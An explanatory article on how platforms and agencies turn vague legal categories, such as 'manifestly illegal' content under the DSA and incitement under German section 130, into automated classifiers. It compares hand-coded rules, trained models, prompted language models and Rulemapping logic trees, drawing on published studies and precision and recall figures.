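# Turning vague legal categories into automated classifiers

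## Vague legal categories and the pipelines that apply them

Many laws impose duties that depend on vague legal categories, which are terms that take judgment to apply in at least some cases. A platform must suspend users who keep posting "manifestly illegal" content, a company must do extra paperwork and testing if its AI system is "high-risk", and a public agency may have to release a document if the "public interest" favours it. Officials, lawyers and judges used to apply such terms one case at a time. Platforms, companies and agencies now apply them to thousands or millions of cases with classifiers, meaning software that assigns a case to a category using fixed rules, a trained model or a prompted language model. A classifier is one part of a compliance pipeline, the process by which an organisation takes in cases, scores them, acts on some, passes some to a person and hears complaints.

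### One post, from report to appeal

In an invented example, a local newspaper in Germany shares a story about a town council that has approved a hostel for asylum seekers. A user comments, "Vermin. Time somebody smoked them out." Another user reports the comment as illegal hate speech.

The pipeline starts with a report. Under Article 16 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, a service that hosts other people's content must provide a way to report illegal content. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a notice must contain a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal, its web address, the reporter's identity and a statement of good faith. The DSA does not list what is illegal. Article 3(h) refers to whatever breaks Union law or the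 law of a member state, so the test for this comment is section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred against national, ethnic or religious groups in a way likely to disturb the public peace. The person reporting the comment has probably never read section 130 and picks an entry from a menu.

That choice is already a legal classification, and help from software can make it worse, so the comment may well reach the platform with the wrong label. Sekwenz and colleagues showed 450 people a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had them file reports. One group worked unaided, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers planted errors in the advice, such as suggesting section 111 (public incitement to crime) for a post that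 belonged under section 130. When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than people who saw one suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote, which were sometimes worse than the unaided group's.

The platform's classifier then scores the comment for hate speech on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is 0.81. The pipeline compares this with thresholds, the scores above which it takes particular actions. The platform might remove anything above 0.95 automatically, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave the rest online. This comment would go into a moderator's queue. Sorting cases by score to decide which ones a person examines is called triage.

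The moderator has to work out who "them" is. If it means the asylum seekers, section 130 may apply. If it means the councillors, the comment may still be an insult or a threat, but under other provisions. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, says people are better than software at this sort of reading, and lists intent, idiom, cultural nuance and irony among the things automated systems miss. Such systems have taken down posts by drag performers after misreading their phrases, and they can let through "88", a code for "Heil Hitler". But McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, argues that software used to triage court cases influences which options people consider, even when it decides nothing itself, and a moderator who sees "hate speech, 0.81" beside the comment is in the same position.

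After the moderator decides, the platform can delete the comment, block it only in Germany, reduce its reach or leave it alone. It then has to tell the reporter what it decided and, if it restricted the comment, give the commenter a statement of reasons. Either of them can complain, and the platform is not allowed to settle the complaint by automated means alone. Enarsson points out that users often have to request human review before they get it, which moves part of the work onto them. By the end, the comment has passed through a menu, a score, two cut-offs, a moderator's reading and perhaps a complaint, without any court looking at it.

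### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a speed that is reasonable in the conditions" is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard much of its content afterwards, case by case. This causes trouble for classifiers, because an organisation that automates a standard has to decide in advance, for many cases at once, what the legislator left open for later.

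Legislators sometimes turn a standard into a rule themselves. The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms that reach "a significant share of the Union population", which is a standard. Recital 76, in the text from the Council of the European Union, makes it a rule by setting the threshold at 45 million active users, a tenth of the population. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.) Who counts as an active user is still open to dispute. Under recital 77, people who only see or hear content on a platform count, but people who reach it incidentally through another service do not. Platforms may discount bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

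The philosopher of law H.L.A. Hart gave the general reason for this vagueness in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't determine whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is one, and whoever drafted the rule may never have considered it. Hart called this property of general words open texture. It affects rules as well as standards, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case.

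The "vermin" comment raises two separate doubts, and only the second is a matter of open texture. The first is who "them" refers to, a question of fact that the rest of the thread might answer. If it refers to the asylum seekers, the second doubt is whether "time somebody smoked them out" amounts to incitement under section 130 or only expresses contempt. More information about the thread may not help with that, because somebody has to decide how far the statute reaches.

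### Three categories, vague in different ways

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning and for a reasonable period, users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". Under Recital 63, content is manifestly illegal where its illegality is "evident to a layperson, without any substantive analysis". The vagueness concerns how evident the illegality is, and much of the difficult material is illegal but not manifestly so.

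A classifier's score usually expresses something like how strongly a post resembles those that people labelled illegal in the training data, so a high score does not establish that illegality is evident. A well-trained model might score "88" in a neo-Nazi thread at 0.99, while a layperson who does not know the code would see only a number. The model could be right that the post is illegal even if the post does not meet the test in recital 63. The article also covers people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices, so the "manifestly" test can also count against the person who reported the comment.

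The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" differently. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it falls on a list, either through its role in certain regulated products or because its use appears in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. That looks much more like a rule, but a system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the argument is then about this exception, which the section on high-risk systems examines in detail. Software can match a product description against a list fairly well, but the exception depends on how people will use the system and what happens to those it affects, which the description may not reveal.

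"Public interest" often has to be weighed against other interests. The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets an authority rely on many of its exemptions only if, "in all the circumstances of the case", the public interest in keeping the exemption "outweighs the public interest in disclosing the information". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits the use of sensitive personal data for reasons of "substantial public interest", provided that the law allowing it is proportionate to its aim. A document's text alone can't settle whether disclosure is in the public interest, because the answer depends on the competing interests and can change over time even if the text doesn't. A model that reads only the document therefore lacks some of the information it needs. The section on balancing covers how organisations try to weigh these interests at scale.

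### Why organisations automate

The most obvious reason to automate these judgments is volume. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can ask search engines to drop certain results about them. Keller (2026), a former Google lawyer who now directs a platform regulation programme at Stanford, reports in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that claimants have since asked Google to remove nearly 7 million web pages. Google considers 3.2 million of those requests legally invalid. Each request requires weighing a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page, and these figures cover only one company and one type of claim.

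Short deadlines add pressure to automate. Recital 87 of the *Digital Services Act* points very large platforms to a 2016 code of conduct that set a benchmark of less than 24 hours for processing valid notifications of illegal hate speech. The EU's regulation on terrorist content gives a platform one hour to comply with a removal order. Enarsson concludes that the 24-hour expectation implicitly requires automated moderation, while the terrorism regulation stresses human oversight to protect lawful speech. Because the 24-hour benchmark covers only valid notifications, a platform must first assess which ones are valid, and with a large enough queue that step is an obvious candidate for software.

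Some law goes further and presupposes automated detection. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019), usually called Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician had sued Facebook to remove a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory, along with any others like it. EU law forbids general monitoring duties, which would require a host to watch everything its users store. The Court held that a national court may nonetheless order a host to remove identical content, whoever posted it. The order may also cover "equivalent" content if the message is essentially unchanged, the elements named in the order are present, and the differences in wording do not require the host to make an independent assessment. The host may therefore use automated search tools.

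The Court tried to keep legal assessment out of the software by having a judge make the legal judgment once, so that the software only looks for matches. But a match can be harmless in a different context. If a court declared the "vermin" comment illegal and somebody then posted the same six words under an article about rats in a sewer, a text-matching tool would remove both. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that critics of the ruling, including Facebook and digital rights activists, objected in particular to the "equivalent" part, which they regarded as itself "a vague concept".

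The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), known as Russmedia, concerned an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on a Romanian classifieds site, publi24.ro, on 1 August 2018. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her request, but copies had already spread to other sites. The first court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court ruled for the company because it was only a host, and the case reached the Court of Justice after a further appeal. In December 2025, the Court held that the marketplace was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement and had its own duties under the GDPR, despite a host's usual protection from liability. Before publication, such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive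 data and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

The judgment requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" but does not mandate a classifier. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, nevertheless expects that services may need new systems, "probably including automated tools", and a large free advertising site seems unlikely to manage without them. The software would have to apply several vague categories. Sensitive data includes claims about a person's sex life, true or false, and the Court wants the term read broadly, though Woods notes that its limits may be unclear. The software would then have to assess consent and the exceptions, one of which is substantial public interest.

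The extent of the duty is disputed. The Court stated that the duty does not amount to general monitoring but, as Woods observes, did not explain further. Keller finds the statement odd, since the site must now assess new uploads independently, which Glawischnig-Piesczek ruled out. She expects cautious platforms to remove lawful speech, and small sites to suffer more than large ones that already have filtering systems. The Hamburg data protection authority (Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) takes a narrower view in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026). It extends the ruling to social media companies that spread personal content in their own interest, but generally excludes advance checks on private users without a specific reason. Commercial accounts get less protection, and the exact duty depends on weighing the type of account, the content, the rights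 involved and the effort required. Hamburg's reading seems more workable, though it replaces a broad duty with another balancing test. Hof's *The Algorithm, Singular* (2026) describes a later ruling under which a service that controls the spread of content by algorithm can lose its protection as a host.

### Counting the errors

Whether any of this software works is partly a matter of counting. Suppose users report 10,000 posts as hate speech, 1,000 of them really are illegal, and the classifier produces these results (the numbers are invented):

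| | Illegal | Lawful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the classifier | 800 | 180 | 980 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,820 | 9,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 180 lawful posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, or cases wrongly put in the category. The 200 illegal posts that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are illegal, here 800 out of 980, or about 82%. Recall is the share of illegal posts that the classifier flagged, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all posts that are illegal, 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

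Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so the step from Glawischnig-Piesczek to Russmedia is bigger than it looks. If the same classifier moves earlier in the pipeline, from reported posts to every new upload, and one upload in a thousand is illegal, it still finds 800 of the 1,000 illegal posts in a million uploads. If it also still flags 2% of lawful posts, as in the table, it produces 19,980 false positives, and precision drops from 82% to just under 4%. That 2% is probably too high, because reported lawful posts look more like hate speech than ordinary holiday photographs do. But even if the classifier wrongly flags only 0.2% of lawful uploads, it produces 1,998 false positives, and fewer than three in ten flagged posts are illegal.

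All these figures assume that we know which posts belong in the "Illegal" column. Each post's reference label is the answer treated as correct, but two competent lawyers could label the "vermin" comment differently. Flagging it would count as a success or a false positive depending on whose label is used. If lawyers who have studied a post cannot agree that it is illegal, that is also good evidence that it is not "manifestly illegal" to a layperson, whatever score the classifier gave it.

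## Turning a legal text into a decision procedure

Before anyone labels the "vermin" comment, the people building the classifier have to decide what a "yes" means. It could mean that the comment is unlawful, that it breaks the platform's own rules, or that a lawyer should look at it. A classifier that does well on one of these questions can do badly on the others.

### Choosing the question

A post can only be judged unlawful under a specific provision. The German Criminal Code deals with incitement to hatred in section 130(1), Holocaust denial in section 130(3) and insult in section 185, and a post can violate one without violating the others. Some provisions also depend on facts outside the post. Section 186 makes it a crime to spread a disparaging factual claim about someone if its truth cannot be established, which a court would have to hear evidence to decide. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher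 (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, add that prosecutors usually pursue insult and defamation only if the victim applies. A platform that searches for these offences on its own initiative will therefore flag many posts that would never reach court.

Whether a post breaks a platform's own rules is easier to decide than whether it is illegal, because the platform writes the rules and can redefine a term whenever moderators keep disagreeing about it. But a post that breaks the rules may still be legal, and the rules can end up replacing the legal category. The two can differ widely. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) took 425 German tweets that an earlier project had classed as abuse or insults, tested them against the EU's criminal-law definition of incitement to hatred or violence, and found that fewer than 1% were punishable.

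The least ambitious question a classifier can answer about a post is whether a lawyer should look at it. A wrong "yes" takes only a few minutes of a lawyer's time, so the classifier can flag generously and pass along any post whose classification depends on outside facts. The team still needs to know the law well enough to say which posts a lawyer would want to see. The lawyer's answer can also depend on which lawyer looks. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with legal or criminological training often disagreed when they applied the same statutes to the same 100 posts.

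### Rules written by hand

There are roughly four ways to build the classifier. Programmers can write the legal rule as code, train a model on cases that people have labelled, or give a language model the legal text and ask for a verdict. A lawyer can also draw the provision as a logic tree, with a language model assessing whether each element is met and ordinary code combining the answers.

The oldest method is to write the law as code by hand. In 1986 a group at Imperial College London published a version of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes a more recent case, a programming language called M++ in which the code follows the French tax code section by section and clause by clause. Tax law suits this method because much of it consists of amounts and dates. The same facts always produce the same result, and a lawyer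 who disagrees can find the line of code responsible. But someone has to supply the facts in a form the program can use, and code cannot calculate whether something "incites hatred" from a date or a sum.

Programmers can write very different software to enforce the same speed limit. In April 2013, Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper written with Lisa Shay and John Nelson, at Stanford, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported. The team recorded a car's speed with a sensor over an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers to write software that would compare the recording with the speed limit and issue mock tickets. Speeding is a strict liability offence, as a blog post from the Uehiro Centre in Oxford explains, so nobody had to judge the driver's intent. The programs still issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor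 reading above the limit.

The programmers had trouble deciding how to count offences. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) lists some of the choices they faced: whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence, whether a run of consecutive readings was a single one, and whether the time spent speeding should affect the severity. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and doesn't face these choices. One subgroup worked from a specification that had been through legal review, and their tickets still varied, but less.

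Adding legal experts to the team probably won't stop people from encoding the same law differently. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher and colleagues (2022) recruited experts in law and in computer science to build tools that tell laypeople whether a statute applies to them. In their preliminary results, they found "considerable variation" in how the experts understood and encoded the same law.

### Training on labelled cases

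A trained model learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to write the rule down. Somebody still has to label the examples, and Zufall and colleagues found a way for laypeople to do it. They turned the EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia, which sets a minimum that every member state must punish, into a series of yes/no questions. Does the post refer to a group, or to a person as a member of one? Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin? Does the post incite hatred or violence against the group or that person?

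The researchers first tested the questions on people. Public prosecutors judged 156 posts, which were invented because real ones would have obliged the prosecutors to investigate each punishable case. Laypeople who had only the text of section 130 agreed poorly with one another. Those who answered the yes/no questions agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors.

Zufall and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a standard language-processing model of the time, on about 1,000 posts, of which only 40 were punishable. When the model predicted punishability directly, its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.28, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the punishable posts. When separate models predicted the target group and the conduct, and a decision tree combined their predictions, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43. The model for incitement to hatred had 14 positive examples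 to learn from and found 7% of them. Among other errors, the direct model flagged a post that repeated the word "deport" without naming any group, and missed an antisemitic chant about building a metro line to Auschwitz.

Forty positives is very few, so this result reflects the small dataset more than the limits of trained classifiers in general. With enough labels, they can be accurate and cheap to run. The deeper limitation is that the model learns only from labeled examples, not from the law itself, so if a court narrows the meaning of "incites", someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the model. Zufall and colleagues recommend against using any legal decision-making system without human supervision.

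### Prompting with the legal text

A language model in principle needs no training examples, and a developer can paste the statute into the prompt. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested how much legal material helps in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*. They used the invented posts from the Zufall dataset and four models from 2024: Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2. Some prompts asked only whether a post was "criminally relevant" under section 130. Others supplied the statutory text, broke the offence into stages, or added definitions and examples from case law. A further set of prompts asked whether the German constitution's free speech article covered the post.

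The researchers measured agreement with expert labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Experts agreed with one another at 0.79. Laypeople reached 0.48 with the yes/no questions and 0.31 with only the statute. The best model result was 0.41, reached twice, both times with prompts that named a legal provision without quoting it. Extra legal detail often made the models worse.

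The models also gave contradictory answers. When the researchers asked Command R+ separately, by title alone, whether a post was protected speech and whether it was incitement, its answers were incompatible for 60% of posts. That rate is high, but it probably overstates the problem because the researchers counted "neither" as incompatible as well as "both", and a post can lose free speech protection as an insult without being incitement.

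### Section 130 as a logic tree

German courts, law firms and public agencies have used a method called Rulemapping for more than two decades. A lawyer draws a provision as a tree, with the legal conclusion at the root and the individual elements as leaves. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested a version in which a language model answers yes or no for each leaf and fixed logic derives the conclusion from those answers.

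For section 130(1) no. 1, the tree looks like this:

- Incitement under section 130(1) no. 1 = attacking action AND suited to disturbing the public peace AND protected target
- Attacking action = incitement to hatred OR call for violent or arbitrary measures
- Protected target = national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR section of the population OR individual attacked for belonging to one of these

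Von Cossel works through a real post from the Zufall dataset that calls "German potatoes" (derogatory slang for ethnic Germans) a "degenerate subhuman race" that deserves to be "wiped out and replaced". The post contains an attacking action because it calls for violence. It also has a protected target, because Germans are a national group and, at about 90% of the country's residents, also a section of its population. But it does not meet the public peace element. On the reading that von Cossel takes from a legal commentary, a post disturbs the public peace in the relevant sense only if the group faces a realistic threat of exclusion, and a demographic majority does not. Because this required element is false, the whole condition is false and the post is not incitement.

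A lawyer might well dispute that reading, and von Cossel presents the post as a contested case. The tree shows exactly where the dispute is but doesn't settle it. The expert who writes the guidance for the public peace leaf decides in advance the outcome for every post that attacks Germans as Germans, and a colleague who relied on a different commentary could reverse all those results by editing one paragraph.

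The "vermin" comment splits up in the same way. The protected target branch covers who "them" refers to, and the attacking action branch covers whether "smoked them out" calls for violence. If "them" means asylum seekers, German law protects them as a section of the population. According to Zufall and colleagues, the EU minimum standard does not cover "refugees" without further specification. A tree built from the Framework Decision could therefore clear a comment that a tree built from section 130 would flag.

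The expert also attaches short notes to each leaf, drawn from commentaries and leading cases, and the language model reads only the notes for the element it is judging. Ordinary code can handle some elements without a language model, such as working out a limitation period from two dates. If a court changes the meaning of an element, the expert updates only that element's leaf.

### What the Rulemapping study found

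Von Cossel compared the tree with two kinds of prompt on six language models. The short prompt named section 130(1) and asked for a yes or no. The long prompt gave the statute, defined each element, explained how the elements combine, and told the model to work through them in the style of a German legal opinion. It therefore supplied much the same legal knowledge as the tree, but a model using it could still reach a verdict that didn't follow from its own findings. In the tree, code derived the verdict from the model's findings.

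The test used the 868 posts on which both of the dataset's lay annotators had agreed:

| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall | Short prompt: precision | Short prompt: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
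| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The three best models had precision of 0.34 to 0.49 with prompts and 0.80 to 0.86 with the tree. These figures imply that about 80 of the 868 posts counted as illegal. GPT-o1 with the short prompt would have flagged roughly 235 posts to catch all of them, while Mistral Large with the tree flagged about 83 and caught about 71.

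Results from the other three models show that the tree does not guarantee accurate classification. DeepSeek V3 found elements too readily, and its precision was only 0.48. GPT-5 mini erred in the opposite direction and missed 86% of the illegal posts. This can happen because the tree marks a post illegal only if all three required elements come out true, so one missed element clears an illegal post and no later step can correct the mistake. Suppose a model recognises each element 90% of the time when it is present, and its mistakes are independent. The tree then finds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of illegal posts. At 52% per element, it finds only 14%, the same share that GPT-5 mini found.

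The headline numbers should be treated with care, partly because Von Cossel left out the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed, which were presumably harder to classify. A smaller test used 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of them illegal. GPT-4o with the tree caught eight of the nine, with five false positives (precision 0.62). With the long prompt, it caught all nine but had 22 false positives. GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, which was legal. These results are broadly consistent with the main test, but with only nine illegal posts, a changed answer on one of them moves recall by 11 percentage points.

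The reference labels also don't quite match the question. Zufall and colleagues left the public peace requirement out of their scheme because the EU treats it as optional for member states. Von Cossel derived the labels from that scheme but tested whether models could apply section 130(1), which includes the requirement. The "German potatoes" post would probably count as punishable under the EU scheme, so the answer in the tree's own worked example might be scored as an error. Zufall and colleagues also counted only 40 punishable posts in their whole dataset after a lawyer settled the annotators' disagreements. That is about half the number von Cossel's figures imply for a smaller set, so the two studies can't have derived illegality in quite the same way.

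Von Cossel also has a stake in the result. The paper lists affiliations with a Max Planck Institute in Hamburg and the Rulemapping Group in Berlin, and the experiments used a proprietary commercial implementation of the method. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the tree and another four to five refining it on about 50 separate cases. Von Cossel describes no similar refinement of the prompts, which may have widened the gap. This doesn't make the result wrong, and the repository contains every model's classifications for others to check. An independent replication on labels that follow section 130 would be much more useful than testing another model.

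### Offensive is not the same as illegal

Von Cossel attributes the low precision of prompting to "scope drift", in which a model treats moral offensiveness as if it were illegality. Despite the name, this confusion need not develop over time. It comes from the training data, because hate speech datasets mostly record whether a post is toxic, and toxicity is much more common than crime. In DeTox, a collection of more than 10,000 German tweets, labels for general toxicity outnumber labels for illegality by about nine to one.

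The task covered only section 130(1), and Holocaust denial falls under section 130(3). Most of the prompted models flagged denial posts anyway, sometimes because a post merely mentioned denial. Such a post might well be illegal, but flagging it was still wrong for this task, and the error matters for a platform that has to tell a user which law a post broke.

Ludwig and colleagues may have the cleanest evidence, because it doesn't depend on precision figures. They replaced section 130 in the prompt with irrelevant provisions, such as section 120, or nonexistent ones, such as section 1000. A model that applied the named provision should have answered "not relevant" every time, which would give a kappa of about 0 against the section 130 labels. Command R+ scored 0.52 with section 120 and 0.41 with section 1000, compared with 0.32 with section 130. The model seems to have been judging whether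 the post was hateful, whichever provision the prompt named.

Including the statutory text helped in some cases. When the prompt contained the text of irrelevant sections, Command R+'s score fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, as it should have, but Qwen 2's score barely changed for most of these sections.

Scope drift is tolerable if the team has chosen the question "should a lawyer look?", because a lawyer can filter out posts that are merely offensive. But if the label is supposed to mean "unlawful" and the pipeline removes posts based on it, scope drift leads to the removal of lawful speech.

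Breaking the offence into elements is sensible, but its success depends on how well the model can judge each one. Ludwig and colleagues also tried classifying in stages, and none of their models scored above 0.21. On the separate stages, Qwen 2 reached 0.68 for calls for violence, but neither of the two models they examined scored above 0.05 for incitement to hatred. Zufall's trained model had failed on the same element, and the lay annotators hardly agreed on it either. Most of the open texture in section 130 seems to lie in this element, and a decision tree can isolate it but doesn't make it easier to judge.

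### Defamation and newer models

GermEval is a German competition in which research teams test systems on the same data. It is hosted by the KONVENS conference, whose call for participation, *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026), lists defamatory offences under sections 185 to 187 as one of the four tasks for 2026. The teams received 3,263 labelled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, about 13% of them criminally relevant, and the organisers scored their systems on another 577.

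The labels came from a scheme with six yes/no steps:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a factual claim or a value judgment?
4. Is it an insult so crude that free speech doesn't protect it?
5. Does it concern a topic of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond criticism mainly to offend the victim?

The procedure stops at the third step for factual claims, because a court would need evidence. It also leaves some value judgments undecided, because the last three steps can point in different directions and a judge would have to weigh them. The competition allowed only "true" and "false", so Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided steps as "not punishable" when they followed the scheme. This is a reasonable default in criminal law, but it means that a "no" can stand for either "lawful" or "impossible to tell from the text", and the difference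 matters to someone deciding whether a lawyer should look at the text.

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for criminal and lawful tweets, so the rare criminal ones count for half. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. With only the section numbers and titles in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.440, less than the roughly 0.47 it would have scored by calling every tweet lawful. When the researchers ran the six steps as separate prompts and added similar labelled examples, it reached 0.716. The smaller open models also did best on average with separate steps, the opposite of what Ludwig and colleagues had found for section 130 a year earlier.

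Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, did slightly better still. A small, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 0.741 this way, though it missed more than half of the criminal tweets. The best configurations of the prompted open models missed between 26% and 57% of them and also flagged too many lawful tweets. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that the systems are suitable for triage before human review but shouldn't moderate unsupervised.

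Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) describe the winning entry in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*. It labelled each tweet by majority vote among nine fine-tuned classifiers, built from two language models, and scored 0.83 on defamation. Fine-tuning beat an optimised prompt for every model they tried, and by 13 points on defamation even for the largest, which had 128 billion parameters.

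Some of that success may come from the data, since the tweets are from a single extremist network and particular words may be enough to predict the label. Gnadt and colleagues also tried a crude method that copies the label of the training tweet with the most similar wording, and it scored 0.644, better than most runs of the smaller models. Steigerwald and colleagues warn that their system would need to be validated again for another platform, language or legal framework.

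Newer models seem to use legal detail better than the 2024 models did, although the offences, metrics and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison. They still need that detail written down, since GPT-5.5 went from useless to respectable largely because of its instructions and examples. Training on labels still helps when a team has a few thousand reliable ones. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may narrow the gap with lawyers further, so it is worth testing them on a team's own cases before ruling out a plain prompt.

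### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some models are now built to apply whatever rules a developer writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy text, without relabelling data or retraining the model. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

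The gpt-oss-safeguard models apply written policies better than the general models they come from. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b. The test is harsh, but even the best downloadable model got at least one policy wrong in more than half of cases. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

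This design suits checking content against an organization's own rules, because the written rules are the whole standard. But most of the interpretation of section 130 is in commentaries and case law, so a developer would have to write those into the policy as well. Von Cossel's long prompt did roughly that, and gpt-oss-120b, the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the larger safeguard model, reached a precision of only 0.37 with it. The fine-tuned version might do better, but someone would have to test it on section 130 to find out.

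Cost also limits where these models can be used in a pipeline. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out the content worth examining, then has a slower reasoning model apply the policy. Von Cossel suggests a similar approach for illegal content, in which a short prompt screens everything and the tree is used to examine what the prompt flags before an expert sees it. A team then doesn't need a single label to decide both whether content is worth examining and whether it is unlawful.

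The model's written reasoning may help people justify a decision, but it needs checking too. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't match the policy the model was supposed to apply. A moderator who copies it into a statement of reasons could cite a rule that doesn't exist.

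## Handling exceptions that require weighing, such as the public interest

Software that misses an element of section 130 lets an illegal post through, but software that misses an exception blocks lawful material. For example, copying part of a film infringes copyright unless the copier is quoting it, parodying it or using it in some other way the law permits.

### Why the exception is harder than the rule

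Software can find nudity or a copied clip in a file, but whether the picture is educational or the clip is a parody depends on who posted it, why, and for whom. Suppose a film critic and a pirate upload the same two minutes of a film, and the critic's review is in the text below the video. A classifier that examines only the video must classify both uploads the same way, so if the critic's use is lawful and the pirate's isn't, it will misclassify one of them. More training data won't fix this, but giving the classifier the review might.

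Even with full context, someone applying a "public interest" exception has to decide how much harm a given amount of news value justifies, and two people with the same information can disagree about that.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a classifier's failure to apply an exception. In a hypothetical example, a nudity classifier that ignores the exception for breast cancer education flags 10,000 pictures, of which 100 teach people about breast cancer and the rest break the rules. Its precision is 99%, even though it wrongly flags all 100 educational pictures.

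### Delisting search results

The EU's "right to be forgotten" is probably the best-known balancing test that private companies apply in bulk. It grew out of a complaint by Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, that Google searches for his name returned 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a person's privacy normally outweighs both the search engine's business interest and the public's interest in finding a page by searching for that person's name. The public's interest can prevail, for instance if the person plays a role in public life. A successful request removes the link from the results of searches for the person's name, but the page stays online and other searches can still lead to it.

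In 2014, Europe's data protection authorities published thirteen criteria for deciding whether a search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name. The criteria include whether the person is a public figure or a child, whether the information is accurate and up to date, whether it concerns their working life, and whether a journalist published it. The authorities said that no single criterion settles a case, and they gave no numerical weights. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU Court of Justice set a stricter test for sensitive data such as health or religion. A search engine may keep a link to such data only if the public's freedom of information strictly requires it.

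The search engine makes the first decision on a right-to-be-forgotten request. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), written by Google employees, describes a manual process in which reviewers considered whether the request was valid, who was making it, what the page contained and where it came from. A requester who is refused can go to a data protection authority or a court. Nobody represents the people who might have searched for the name, so their interest counts only to the extent that the reviewer considers it.

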